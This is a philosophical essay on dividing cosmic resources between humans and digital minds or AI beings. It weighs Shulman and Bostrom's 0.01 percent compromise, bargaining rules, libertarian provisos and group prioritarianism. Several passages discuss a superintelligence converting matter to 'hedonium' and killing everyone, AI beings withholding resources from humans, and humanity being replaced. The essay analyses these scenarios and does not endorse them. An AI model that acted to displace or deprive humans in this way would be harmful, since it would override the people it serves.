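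### Whether indifference makes sense when the surplus is astronomical

Suppose everyone on Earth lives well for eighty years, and AI beings who hold 20 billion galaxies could give them all another thousand good years by handing over the light of one dim star. The AI beings refuse. If eighty years is enough, the negative thesis implies that their refusal is not unjust. Many people would find that very hard to accept, because the humans would gain so much and the AI beings would hardly notice the loss.

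Crisp thinks it plausible that above the threshold we should simply do the most good, so the thousand years would count in favour of giving up the star. But the good the AI beings could do with the star would count in favour of keeping it. If super-beneficiaries could get a million good years from the same light, they should keep that star and, for the same reason, every other star, leaving humans with exactly enough.

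Sufficientarians who follow Shields can say that everybody has a right to enough and leave open whether humans also have a fair claim to some of the surplus. *Why not More Equality?* associates Shields with agnosticism about inequality above the threshold, which it distinguishes from indifference. But agnosticism does not settle whether the AI beings should hand over the star. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, considers adding a limit on how much anyone may hold. Under such a limit, the AI beings would be wrong to refuse if refusing left them with more than they were entitled to keep, but the limit alone would not establish that the excess should go to humans.

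The remaining option is to deny that eighty years is enough. Huseby notes that the negative thesis becomes less controversial as the threshold rises. If enough means the "fantastically good life" that Bostrom and Shulman describe, perhaps including thousands of healthy years, the refusal leaves humans below the threshold and the objection disappears. People who already had such lives would have a much weaker case for another star. But nobody has estimated how much energy such a life would take, and the 500 watts needed for a decent life are a poor guide.

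## The argument that a ten-thousandth would satisfy almost everyone

Shulman and Bostrom look for a share small enough that AI beings would hardly miss it and large enough that humans would have little reason to want more. Their argument for 0.01 percent doesn't require anyone to say how much is enough.

### Everything to one side, or nearly everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

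- humans get all resources;
- super-beneficiaries get all resources;
- super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, prefers to give super-beneficiaries everything. As long as super-beneficiaries can make more of their kind, they can use more resources, so total well-being keeps rising until humans have given up all they own. Shulman and Bostrom's simple utilitarian case for letting humanity perish also assumes that everyone complies with the theory.

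If well-being is proportional to resources, giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of them and humans the rest is slightly more than 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, because the humans' well-being also counts. By the standard of ordinary human concerns, the best policy gives humans everything. Shulman and Bostrom think the compromise may still be more than 90 percent as good as that, because an economy with digital minds would be many orders of magnitude richer than today's.

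They conclude that, before anyone knows the outcome, it seems attractive to make the compromise more likely and both extremes less likely. Suppose humans and AI beings would otherwise fight over everything, with even odds. If digital minds get 120 times as much life out of the same energy, a total utilitarian would consider a human victory less than 1 percent as good as an AI victory. She would value the fight at about half of the best outcome, and the compromise at 99.99 percent of it. A human who considers the compromise 90 percent as good as victory would also prefer it to an even chance of winning, and should fight only if the chance of winning is above 90 percent.

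*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises several doubts about the paper. One is that Shulman and Bostrom treat the likely number of digital minds as evidence that they would use resources efficiently, though a large population could just as well be inefficient. Another is that they give little evidence that digital minds would need fewer resources than humans to stay alive. If correct, these objections weaken the case for giving humans nothing, but not the case for the compromise. A total utilitarian who thought humans produced as much well-being per watt as digital minds would lose nothing by leaving humans 0.01 percent.

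The commentary also questions the example of a basic income that falls until humans starve. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people consider this unfair discrimination. A government could presumably pay humans more than digital minds for the same reason, if humans need more to live. That would justify paying humans enough to live on, which might be much more or much less than 0.01 percent of the total.

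### Bostrom's Milky Way preserve

Bostrom had suggested a similar compromise in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. He imagines telling such an AI to do whatever is morally right, and supposes that the right thing is to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert everything within reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. This would probably kill everyone, because human brains are not the most efficient arrangement.

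Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way as a preserve where humans and other animals could thrive for billions of years and perhaps develop into something greater. A hundred billion other galaxies could still be used for pleasure. Measured by starlight, this preserve is one hundred-thousandth the size of 0.01 percent of the reachable universe.

Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects to Bostrom's claim that choosing the preserve is consistent with giving morality great weight. He imagines Bostrom writing the AI's final lines of code and deciding whether to include the preserve. The other galaxies will be full of pleasure either way, so the decision affects only the Milky Way. The Milky Way might contain 10^24 thriving beings with the preserve, or 10^45 even happier ones without it. Haggstrom argues that if the moral theory is true, choosing the preserve would be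 far worse than any other immoral act ever carried out on Earth. Excusing the loss because it is a small fraction of the total seems no better than excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he denies that morality, on this theory, allows it.

I think Haggstrom is right about his example, but fractions do matter when the outcome is uncertain. A total utilitarian who would otherwise face a fight with even odds has good reason to accept 99.99 percent. Haggstrom's programmer faces no such risk, because he can have 100 percent by leaving out a few lines of code.

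It also matters whether the beings who lose out already exist. If nobody has settled the Milky Way, the 10^45 happy beings are only possible people, and many philosophers deny that failing to create someone wrongs them. If those beings are already alive and would die to make room for the preserve, they have a very strong complaint. The preserve is therefore much easier to justify if AI beings set it aside before they expand. Haggstrom's utilitarian sees no difference, because total happiness is the same in both cases.

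### Whether humans would keep 90 percent of the value

Shulman and Bostrom do not derive the 90 percent figure. The Forum commentary suggests that they may be relying on diminishing returns, meaning that extra resources help people less once they are very well off. It also notes that Bostrom was sceptical of this in his earlier paper "Astronomical Waste", because new technology might let people reach very high well-being by using enormous amounts of resources. Both papers are tentative, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the figure still needs support.

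One way to test the argument is to assume that human value increases with the logarithm of resources, so that every tenfold increase adds one unit of value. If today's energy use has a value of zero and the total available is M times today's use, then having everything is worth log10(M). A 0.01 percent share is four tenfold steps smaller, so it is worth log10(M) - 4, and humans keep 1 - 4/log10(M) of the full value.

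The Sun gives off about 2 × 10^13 times as much energy as humans use, so going from our current use to its full output would take about 13.3 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase adds the same value, a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, which is four increases fewer, would still provide about 70 percent of the value gained from having all of it.

| Total to be divided | As a multiple of today's use | Value kept with 0.01 percent | Share needed to keep 90 percent |
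|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 2 × 10^13 | 70 percent | 4.7 percent |
| The Milky Way's starlight | 2 × 10^24 | 84 percent | 0.4 percent |
| The reachable universe's starlight | 2 × 10^33 | 88 percent | 0.05 percent |

On this curve, 0.01 percent of the reachable universe is worth 88 percent as much as all of it. This is close to the 90 percent that Shulman and Bostrom offered only as a possibility, though reaching 90 percent would require a total about five million times larger. For the Sun's resources alone, the same share is worth only 70 percent as much as the whole, so a human with an 80 percent chance of winning everything would do better to fight than to accept it.

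Setting the value of today's use at zero may make the compromise look worse than it is, because people also value being alive at today's level. If we instead measure from extinction, humanity's existence at today's level has some value of its own. For 0.01 percent of the Sun's output to provide 90 percent of the value of owning all of it, that existence would have to be worth twice as much as the whole gain from today's level to owning the Sun. For the same share of the reachable universe, it would have to be worth only a fifth as much as the gain from today's level to owning the reachable universe. Plenty of people would accept the second assumption, and some would accept both.

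If the value people get from resources levels off completely, 0.01 percent of cosmic resources could be worth nearly as much to them as all of them. Suppose people get half of all possible value at a million times today's energy use, and further gains shrink toward nothing. A 0.01 percent share of the Sun's output, which is two billion times today's use, would give them more than 99.9 percent of that value. If reaching half took a billion times today's use, the same share would give them only 67 percent.

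A steeper curve gives a very different result. If value increases with the square root of resources, counting from zero, then 0.01 percent of resources provides only 1 percent of the value of having them all, however large the total is. Someone who wants there to be as many biological humans as possible might value each additional star as much as the last, in which case 0.01 percent of resources provides only 0.01 percent of the value. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much humans value additional resources, which is partly an empirical matter.

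Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains why this matters for moral compromise. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other accessible galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority has little use for more galaxies. Two groups that value every galaxy equally, but want to fill them with different things, usually have much less to gain from a deal. Forethought suggests that great wealth and long, AI-assisted reflection could make views that value every galaxy equally more common, in which case a small share would satisfy fewer people than it would today.

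### What rules of division would give humans

Even if 0.01 percent is worth 90 percent of everything to humans, that doesn't explain why they should get exactly 0.01 percent. On the logarithmic curve, Bostrom's Milky Way preserve is worth 73 percent as much as the whole reachable universe. With a share 100,000 times smaller than 0.01 percent, humans would lose only another 15 percentage points of value. With a share ten times larger, they would still leave a total utilitarian 99.9 percent of what she wanted. Shulman and Bostrom's number shows how small a sacrifice a compromise could require, but they didn't derive it from a rule for dividing resources.

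Bargaining theory has such a rule. John Nash's solution to a two-sided bargain chooses the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, where each side counts its gain from what it would have without an agreement. Suppose humans and AI beings bargain over the Sun's output. Without a deal, humans keep today's energy use and AI beings get nothing. Humans value resources logarithmically, as before, and AI beings value every watt equally. If x is the fraction that goes to humans, the rule picks the x that maximises

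(1 - x) × log10(2 × 10^13 × x).

This product is 9.3 when humans get 0.01 percent. It peaks at 11.4 when they get about 3.5 percent, then falls to 11.1 at 10 percent and 6.5 at an equal split. So humans get 350 times as much under Nash's rule as under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, and keep 89 percent of the full value. If the two sides bargain over the reachable universe instead, humans get about 1.4 percent.

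The result depends a great deal on what happens without a deal. AI beings who already control the Sun would still have some of its output. If they could count on about 99.8 percent of it whatever humans did, Nash's rule would give humans 0.01 percent, because humans could deny them so little. Shulman and Bostrom similarly worry that basing claims on bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". This approach also gives no guidance to someone who wants to help the vulnerable whatever their bargaining power.

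The result also depends on whether the parties bargain over resources separately or together. If they settle the Sun first and then bargain over an identical star on the same terms, humans start the second negotiation with 3.5 percent of a star. They have less to gain from an agreement and can more easily walk away, so Nash's rule gives them about 29 percent of the second star. If the parties had bargained over both stars together, humans would have got a little under 3.5 percent of the total.

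Resources could also be divided according to moral uncertainty. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) examines an approach that gives each moral theory a share of one's resources in proportion to one's credence in it, meaning how likely one thinks it is to be true, and then lets imaginary representatives of the theories bargain. Suppose an AI being has 90 percent credence in total utilitarianism and 10 percent in a view on which humans should have everything. Before any bargaining, it would set aside 10 percent of its resources for humans, a thousand times the share Shulman and Bostrom propose. To arrive at 0.01 percent, it would have to be 99.99 percent sure that humans were owed nothing, and few philosophers are that sure of anything in ethics.

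Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, instead treat credences roughly as each theory's bargaining power in a version of Nash's solution. With the same curves and fallbacks as before, a 10 percent credence in the pro-human view gives humans about 0.4 percent of the Sun's output, and a 0.2 percent credence gives them 0.01 percent.

Shulman and Bostrom note that, under some other ways of handling uncertainty, the enormous amount of well-being at stake could make it right to spend everything on creating super-beneficiaries and leave nothing for humans, even if one thinks this is probably not the best use of resources. They find it more plausible that one should set something aside for existing humans, but their argument does not determine how much.

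### Whether humans would be entitled to the share

If humans are entitled to 0.01 percent, rather than just holding it under a good deal, AI beings would wrong them by taking it back, even when the deal no longer served the AI beings' purposes. Shulman and Bostrom claim less than this, describing the protection of human property and privileges as defensible at least as a "wise practical compromise", whether or not the best moral theory would recommend it. Bostrom conceded even more in 2014, when he said that someone who prefers to set aside the Milky Way for humans does not put acting permissibly above everything else. On the moral theory he was considering, humans would have no right to the galaxy they kept.

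Shulman and Bostrom favor the compromise because it guards against moral error, reflects the variety of moral views, takes account of strategy, and is politically realistic. Some of these reasons could lapse. If, a million years from now, the AI beings had become certain of total utilitarianism and had nothing left to fear from humans, they would have no need to hedge and no strategic reason to keep the deal. They might still respect that humans see things differently, but a total utilitarian would need some further reason to give up resources for that.

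If AI beings had actually agreed to leave humans 0.01 percent, humans could hold them to it, since a promise usually still binds after it becomes inconvenient. But showing that both sides *would* accept a deal doesn't show that they did. Digital minds created later wouldn't have promised anything, though their designers might have given them a desire to uphold the deal.

Shulman and Bostrom compare humans to other minorities whom many people think it acceptable to support at great expense, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. An elderly person has a claim to care that her neighbours must respect even if they would rather spend the money on something else, whereas the Royal Family's palaces seem to depend much more on the public's willingness to keep paying for them. The comparison shows that supporting humans could be permissible, but not whether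 humans would have a claim to that support or would depend on others' willingness to provide it.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking the influence of utilitarians at AI companies, argues that the compromise would leave humans in "a terrarium", and that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AI beings would almost certainly choose the AI beings. But 0.01 percent of the reachable universe is two million galaxies, so "terrarium" is a poor description. The second criticism is more serious. If the only reason to spare humans is that it requires giving up so little, the reason disappears when sparing them means giving up a lot. This could happen if the choice were between a future with safe humans and a much larger digital civilisation that might kill them.

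The case for a reserve would be stronger if preserving what already exists were valuable in itself. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose keeping Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other Earth life, and turning the rest of the accessible universe into whatever has the most moral value. They defend this partly as a compromise and partly as insurance, since Earth would still be there if the attempt to improve the universe went wrong and filled it with worthless smiley faces. They also consider whether, because of Earth's living world, preservation is worth more than improvement on Earth but less everywhere else. In that case, sparing Earth would be the best policy even for AI beings who were certain of their values and had nothing to fear. Baum and Owe admit that they can't definitively refute the view that Earth should be improved as well.

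Humans could also be entitled to a share under a duty to rescue, because providing it would take so little sacrifice. A man who can pull a drowning child out of a pond and suffer only wet shoes has to do it, even if the child never bargained with him. But his duty is only to rescue the child, and it doesn't entitle the child to 0.01 percent of his wealth. If AI beings have a similar duty to humans, the share they owe depends on what humans need, which might be only a habitable Earth, however much else the AI beings control.

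## Dividing resources fairly among humans and digital minds

A fair share could be much larger than what a duty to rescue requires, because it depends on who else has a claim to the same resources.

### Equal claims to what nobody made

Left-libertarians hold that each person owns herself and that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources, because nobody made them. A carpenter owns the work she puts into a chair, but she didn't make the tree, and cutting it down takes something from everyone else.

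In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner proposes meeting this claim with a payment. Whoever takes a natural resource pays its unimproved value into a fund that is divided equally among everyone. The unimproved value is what others would bid for the resource before anyone worked on it. If two people share an island and hold land worth 80 and 20, they pay in those amounts and each gets 50 back. The larger landholder therefore gives the smaller one 30, whether or not the smaller one needs it. AI beings who took a galaxy would pay for it in the same way, and humans could spend their share of the fund on galaxies or anything else.

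In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka argues that equal amounts are unfair to people who can do less with them. He holds that a person may take unowned resources only if she leaves enough for everyone else to acquire a share that gives them the same opportunity for welfare as hers. He imagines an island where disabled people own the whole beach and able-bodied people own the farmland. The farmers trade food for access to the beach, so both groups can live equally well without anyone being forced to help. Peter Vallentyne also favours equal opportunity for a good life, and would use payments like Steiner's to promote it.

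Humans living among super-beneficiaries would be like Otsuka's disabled islanders, because they would get much less well-being from each watt. Otsuka's rule would compensate them for this difference, but Steiner's would not.

### Three rules for the same population

Suppose ten billion (10^10) humans share the reachable universe with a hundred trillion (10^14) digital minds, and each digital mind gets 10,000 (10^4) times as much well-being as a human from the same resources. Suppose also that well-being is proportional to resources. In the table, 1 is the well-being a human gets from an equal share.

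| Rule | Humanity's share | Well-being of each human | Well-being of each digital mind | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources per head | 10^10 ÷ (10^10 + 10^14) = about 0.01 percent | 1 | 10,000 | about 10^18 |
| Equal well-being per head | about 50 percent | about 5,000 | about 5,000 | about 5 × 10^17 |
| Largest total well-being | nothing | 0 | 10,001 | 0.01 percent more than with equal resources |

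Dividing resources so that everyone lives equally well gives humanity half of them. Each human needs 10,000 times the resources of a digital mind to live equally well, but there are 10,000 digital minds for every human.

A total utilitarian who moved from equal resources to the largest total well-being would raise each digital mind's well-being by 0.01 percent and take everything from the humans. Moving from equal resources to equal well-being would make each human 5,000 times better off and each digital mind half as well off. Digital minds could therefore accept equal resources with almost no loss, but would have a serious complaint about equal well-being.

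The utilitarian result also depends on the assumption that well-being is proportional to resources. If each tenfold increase in resources instead adds the same amount of well-being, and that amount is 10,000 times larger for a digital mind than for a human, total well-being is highest when each digital mind has 10,000 times the resources of a human. Humanity then gets about one hundred-millionth of all resources.

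Even the equal share of 0.01 percent comes to 4 × 10^32 watts per person, the output of about a million Suns and far more than any plausible threshold for having enough. If only our Sun's output were available, the same share would give each person about 3.8 trillion watts, or a fifth of what all humans together use today.

The example's match with Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 percent is a coincidence. If there are r digital minds per human, each e times as efficient as a human at turning resources into well-being, humanity gets 1/(1 + r) under equal resources and e/(e + r) under equal well-being. With a million digital minds per human, each still 10,000 times as efficient, these shares are about 0.0001 percent and 1 percent. With 10,000 digital minds per human, each a million times as efficient, equal well-being would give humanity 99 percent.

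That last result seems backwards, because digital minds get fewer resources the better they are at using them. Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem in "What is Equality?" (1981), where a man named Louis deliberately acquires expensive tastes. Equal welfare would require others to give Louis extra money, which Dworkin thinks is unfair to them. Humans didn't choose bodies that need food and warm rooms, so they seem more like people with a disability than like Louis. But if anyone could become a digital mind safely and cheaply, a person who chose to keep her body might be harder to distinguish from Louis.

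It is also uncertain whether the person who woke up in the computer would be the one who underwent the procedure. If someone reasonably believes that the procedure would kill her, the resources she needs to live without it are not a luxury.

### Counting heads

Equal division also requires deciding who counts as one claimant. If each digital mind made nine copies of itself just before the division, humanity's share would fall from 0.01 percent to 0.001 percent under equal resources, and from half to about 9 percent under equal well-being. If all the digital minds merged into one, equal resources would give that mind about one ten-billionth of the total and humanity the rest.

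A page on space property law from the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, describes the same difficulty with radio frequencies. An international conference gave each country a slot, so small countries got large amounts of bandwidth that they could sell. According to the page, people could also game a basic income paid out of natural resources. Alaska can count the residents who receive its oil dividend over a year, but a digital population might double in an afternoon.

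One solution is to treat all copies of a mind as a single claimant. This would remove the incentive to copy oneself before resources are divided, but it seems unfair to copies who have lived apart for a thousand years and have different friends and ambitions. Treating humans and digital minds as two groups would avoid counting individuals, but it requires some reason to give groups weight apart from their members.

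### Whether equal claims extend to space and to AI beings

Nobody made the stars either, so left-libertarians have no obvious reason to exclude resources in space. Including them could leave humans owing money or being owed it, depending on how much of space is divided. If people and digital minds divided only the planets of the solar system, and the unimproved value of a planet depended on its mass, humanity's 0.01 percent would not cover Earth, and people who wanted to keep it would have to pay the difference into Steiner's fund. If they divided the reachable universe instead, Earth would be a negligible part of humanity's share, and the fund would owe them almost the full value of that share.

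Collecting the payments would also be difficult. News that an AI being in the Andromeda galaxy had stopped paying would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and a collector would take even longer to reach Andromeda. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests sending an AI enforcer with every colony ship, partly because enforcement at such distances has to be local, and considers letting the enforcer collect taxes for public goods. Enforcers might collect payments into an equal fund in a similar way. But even an honest enforcer couldn't send anything back from the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of space would have put Earth permanently out of reach by the time the ship arrived.

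It is less clear that AI beings would be among the claimants. Steiner has to explain why parents don't own their children, since people normally own what they make. His answer is that parents make children partly from genetic information, a natural resource they don't fully own. A company that built a digital mind from chips it bought and code its employees wrote could argue that this answer doesn't apply. But if the company trained the mind on centuries of other people's writing, the mind wouldn't be entirely the company's work.

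If companies owned their digital minds, humans would be the only claimants to natural resources, and their share would rise from 0.01 percent to 100 percent. That is very hard to accept if the digital minds have lives that matter to them. But left-libertarians don't have to recognise every being with moral status as a claimant. Steiner gives rights only to beings that can make choices about those rights, so a digital mind that felt pleasure and pain but never made a choice would get nothing. The same theory excludes infants and animals, which many people consider a good reason to reject it.

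Mathias Risse argues in *On Global Justice* (2012) that humankind owns the Earth in common because nobody made its resources and everyone needs them to live. He rejects dividing the resources equally, partly because nobody can value such different resources on a common scale. Instead, he holds that common owners are entitled to an equal opportunity to meet their basic needs from what they own together.

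Basing ownership on need gives people a strong claim to Earth but a much weaker one to Andromeda, since they can meet their basic needs without another galaxy. If only humans are co-owners, AI beings have no right to take the planet, however efficiently they would use it. But digital minds also need energy, and the Sun's energy is a resource nobody made. If need makes someone a co-owner, it is hard to see why having a biological body should matter.

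Counting AI beings as co-owners could weaken humanity's claim to Earth. Risse thinks that a country whose people make relatively little use of its resources should admit more immigrants. Digital minds who could fit a trillion of their kind into one of Earth's deserts might likewise see a planet of ten billion humans as badly underused. But if they had plenty of room elsewhere, they would not need to move to Earth to meet their basic needs.

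International law has a version of common ownership that extends beyond Earth. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which argues for keeping space as a commons, notes that until recently the usual reading of the Outer Space Treaty ruled out appropriating any land or resources in space. The later Moon Agreement describes the Moon as the heritage of all mankind and gives countries without space programmes a basis for claiming part of what others gain there. Neither treaty settles whether "mankind" could include minds that humans have built.

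### What the first to arrive would have to leave

Other philosophers let whoever arrives first keep what they take, as long as they leave something for others. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a person comes to own something by working on it, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for everyone else. He gave the example of a man who takes a long drink from a river, which harms nobody because a whole river of the same water remains.

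Robert Nozick asks in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether an astronaut who cleared a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. A generous rule would let the first AI probe to leave the solar system claim nearly everything. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize unowned resources in the solar system and make its advantage last.

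Locke's condition works well for the first few galaxies, since an AI being who takes one out of 20 billion leaves plenty of others. But somebody who takes the last one breaks the condition, because she leaves nothing for a latecomer. Nozick points out that the person before her then also seems to have broken it, by leaving only a galaxy that nobody could rightfully take, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first person. Read strictly, the condition stops anyone from permanently owning any part of a limited supply. One way to avoid this is to let each claimant take no more than an equal share, which in the example gives humans 0.01 percent again.

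Locke also thought that nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils. Uncaptured starlight is lost at once. If humans set aside two million galaxies and left them unused, AI beings could compare humans to a farmer who fences off an orchard and lets the fruit rot. Humans could defend their claim better if they were saving matter for later.

Nozick prefers a weaker condition. People who can no longer use a resource freely must be no worse off than they would have been if nobody had appropriated it, but they needn't have a chance to own anything similar. The taker may compensate them to meet this condition. But the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever she likes. AI beings who surrounded the Sun with collectors and sold its light back to people on Earth would be like that owner, so they would have to let enough sunlight through or provide something as good.

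If humans could never have left the solar system without AI beings, Nozick's condition might require AI beings to do little more than leave Earth alone. People would keep the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 4 × 10^-30 of the starlight in the reachable universe. AI beings could even take Earth if they gave everybody an equally good life somewhere else, though probably nothing could fully replace the planet for people who love it.

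But humans might eventually have settled other galaxies by themselves. If they could have used a million galaxies in a universe that nobody owned, AI beings would have to leave them at least that well off. So Nozick's condition could require leaving humans anything from a single planet to a sizeable part of the reachable universe, depending on what they would have done over the next few billion years.

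G. A. Cohen objects that Nozick compares appropriation with the wrong alternative. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), he imagines two people living off common land until one takes all of it and offers the other a job that pays slightly more than she made before. She is no worse off than under common use, so Nozick has to allow the appropriation. But she might have been much better off if she had taken the land first, or if they had divided it. Humans who received better medicine in exchange for losing every galaxy but their own could make the same complaint.

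Fabian Wendt proposes a different condition in "The Sufficiency Proviso" (2017). He argues that private property is justified because it allows people to pursue long-term projects, such as building a house or raising a family. For the same reason, a system of private property must leave everyone enough to pursue such projects. Under this condition, AI beings could own galaxies only if humans had enough for their own projects, which takes more than food and shelter.

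Wendt's condition doesn't specify a proportion. If half a gigawatt per person were enough for ten billion people to pursue their projects, AI beings would have to leave about one part in 80 million of the Sun's output. Doubling the number of digital minds wouldn't change this amount, though it would halve humanity's share under an equal division. AI beings might also have to leave access to other stars for people whose projects depended on travel. But if one person's project was to fill a galaxy with sculptures, the condition wouldn't entitle her to the galaxy, because she could pursue other worthwhile projects.

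Requiring settlers to leave a share for others doesn't prevent a wasteful race to take the rest. Forethought's essay on nightwatchmen warns that settlers might burn much of a star's energy launching faster probes to reach the next star before their rivals. Even if this harmed nobody on Earth, it would leave less for everybody to divide. An agreement to assign claims before anyone sets out could avoid this waste.

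### A market in galaxies

In July 2026 a group of forecasters published a detailed proposal for assigning such claims as part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, which the forecasters recommend but don't predict. Their plans for space are in an epilogue and a supplement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that they left these plans out of the main story because they feared that auctions for galaxies would put off Washington policymakers.

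Readers who discuss these plans say that people would receive claims to cosmic resources and could trade them for assets on Earth. One reader puts the expected value of each person's claim at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. Ten billion such claims would use up everything, so digital minds would get nothing from the initial division. The proposal therefore starts from nearly the opposite of AI beings controlling almost everything, but the same rules could be used to divide a smaller human share.

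Trade could make everyone better off. A farmer who never wants to leave Earth might give two galaxies to someone who wants to found a civilisation, in exchange for a better house. In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, though, wealthy people end up with many of the galaxies, and wealth held before superintelligence becomes permanent ownership of space. *AI 2040* apparently presents this as a tolerable flaw in a very good future.

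Some readers doubt that wealthy people could buy so much, because ten billion people would be offering enormous claims in exchange for a limited supply of earthly goods. This is less reassuring if the buyers are AI beings, who could offer cures, robots and thousands of years of entertainment. Humans might sell their whole share within a generation, leaving humanity with hardly any space despite a fair initial division and no theft.

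The result would be harder to defend if the initial distribution of wealth were unfair. *On owning galaxies*, an essay about property after superintelligence, doubts that an AI system with humanity's interests at heart would preserve the arbitrary distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. A person born into a poor family in 2020 has no less claim to Andromeda than a person who owned shares in an AI company. Giving everyone an equal claim corrects for this at the start, but if people can sell their claims, their earlier wealth still affects who ends up owning what.

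The scheme could also affect what people do before superintelligence arrives. The supplement warns that if people expect the division to depend on bargaining power, they will spend the crucial years competing for position instead of reducing the danger. Letting people buy galaxies with their wealth gives them a similar reason to get rich quickly, even by opposing safety measures that slow them down. The epilogue also considers giving 10 percent of resources to people who behaved altruistically. This might encourage some good behaviour, but it would also encourage people to look altruistic.

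The supplement introduces the idea of sending an AI enforcer, or "nightwatchman", with every probe to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought would let it enforce contracts as well. The nightwatchman could then protect the farmer from theft, but it would also enforce a sale she later regretted.

### Claims that nobody can sell and space that nobody owns yet

A critic of *AI 2040* has suggested making each person's share inalienable, so that its owner can't sell it, borrow against it or rent it out for a thousand years. This is one of the critic's two proposals for limiting the concentration of ownership without taking anybody's existing wealth. The critic worries that inequality would affect lifespans as well as luxuries, since a person with more resources might live much longer.

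Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows what could go wrong if people can sell their shares of cosmic resources. The government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of buyers gained control of much of the economy. Inalienable claims would prevent this. Americans already can't sell their future Social Security benefits, and most countries forbid people to sell a kidney.

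The supplement considers a milder rule that would make people wait before selling, but acknowledges that even this is somewhat paternalistic. A permanent ban would stop the farmer from ever getting her better house. It could also waste a lot of starlight if people had no use for their galaxies and couldn't rent them to anyone who did. The critic replies that owners could have machines mine their share and send the output home. That might work for nearby stars, but most of the reachable universe is too far away to send anything back to Earth.

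A more flexible ban could cover only the part of a share that a person needs for a long and independent life, leaving her free to sell the rest. If half a gigawatt were enough for such a life, the protected part would be a tiny fraction of one star's output, and people could still trade nearly all of the human share. Such a ban would protect people from poverty but do little to stop a few buyers from acquiring most of the galaxies.

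The critic also suggests leaving most of space unassigned for now. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth, then decide on each further 1,000-light-year shell through some later competition or civic process. If the rules for one shell turned out badly, they could choose better ones for the next.

The shells would contain vastly different amounts of resources. The first would have roughly ten million stars, or one for every thousand people. Many shells between the Milky Way and Andromeda would contain almost nothing, while a shell near the edge of the reachable universe would contain around 3,600 galaxies. Dividing space by resources rather than by distance would avoid this problem.

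The supplement's own version does so by releasing 10 percent of resources immediately, 10 percent after a century, 10 percent after a millennium, and so on. Waiting a thousand years before setting out for distant galaxies would put about one in five million of them out of reach, a small loss for the chance to correct a serious mistake. But if each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth would be released after ten billion years. By then, the expansion of space would have put most of the still unassigned galaxies out of reach, unless somebody had already settled them.

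Later rounds would also need rules about who could take part. As the critic recognises, a person who received a large share in the first round could use it to make herself more capable and win the second. Digital minds could gain a similar advantage by becoming more numerous. If there were 10^18 of them by the second round and still only ten billion humans, equal shares per head would give humanity 0.000001 percent of what was left, down from 0.01 percent in the first round. Reserving a fixed part of every round for humans would prevent that decline, but digital minds created after the first round could reasonably object to getting less because of when they were made.

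## Giving humanity weight as a group

Reserving a fixed share for humans in every division of resources requires a reason to treat humanity as one party instead of ten billion separate claimants. Hong offers one in a theory he calls group prioritarianism. He assumes that sacrificing all of humanity to super-beneficiaries would be wrong even if it increased total well-being, and he wants an explanation of why it would be wrong that people who care only about well-being could accept. He thinks philosophers could become a danger to humanity if they taught that replacing it was obligatory.

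### Why counting individuals does not protect humanity

Hong describes an exchange of one happy human for ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. If this exchange always makes the world better, then repeating it until no humans remain gives the best world.

Prioritarianism doesn't prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the view as applying a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's lifetime well-being, then adding up the results. If the function is the square root, a human with a well-being of 1 contributes 1 and a super-beneficiary with a well-being of 100 contributes 10. The exchange is still an improvement, though it multiplies value by 100 instead of 1,000.

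Limiting how much one individual can count doesn't help either. *The Monstrous Conclusion* (2024) defends such a limit, which prevents a single enormously happy being from outweighing every possible population. But the limit does little when there are many such beings. Hong points out that even if well-being beyond the best human life counted for nothing, ten beings at least as happy as a given human would together still count for more than that human.

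Hong therefore applies the function to groups. In his notation, the overall value O of a population X is

O(X) = g(w_s(x_s)) + g(w_h(x_h)).

Here x_s and x_h are the percentages of resources that go to super-beneficiaries and humans, and w_s and w_h convert those percentages into each group's total well-being. The function g keeps rising but flattens out, so the more well-being a group already has, the less value a further unit adds. Once there are many blissful AI beings, a watt can do more good if it goes to humans, even though an AI being would get more well-being from it.

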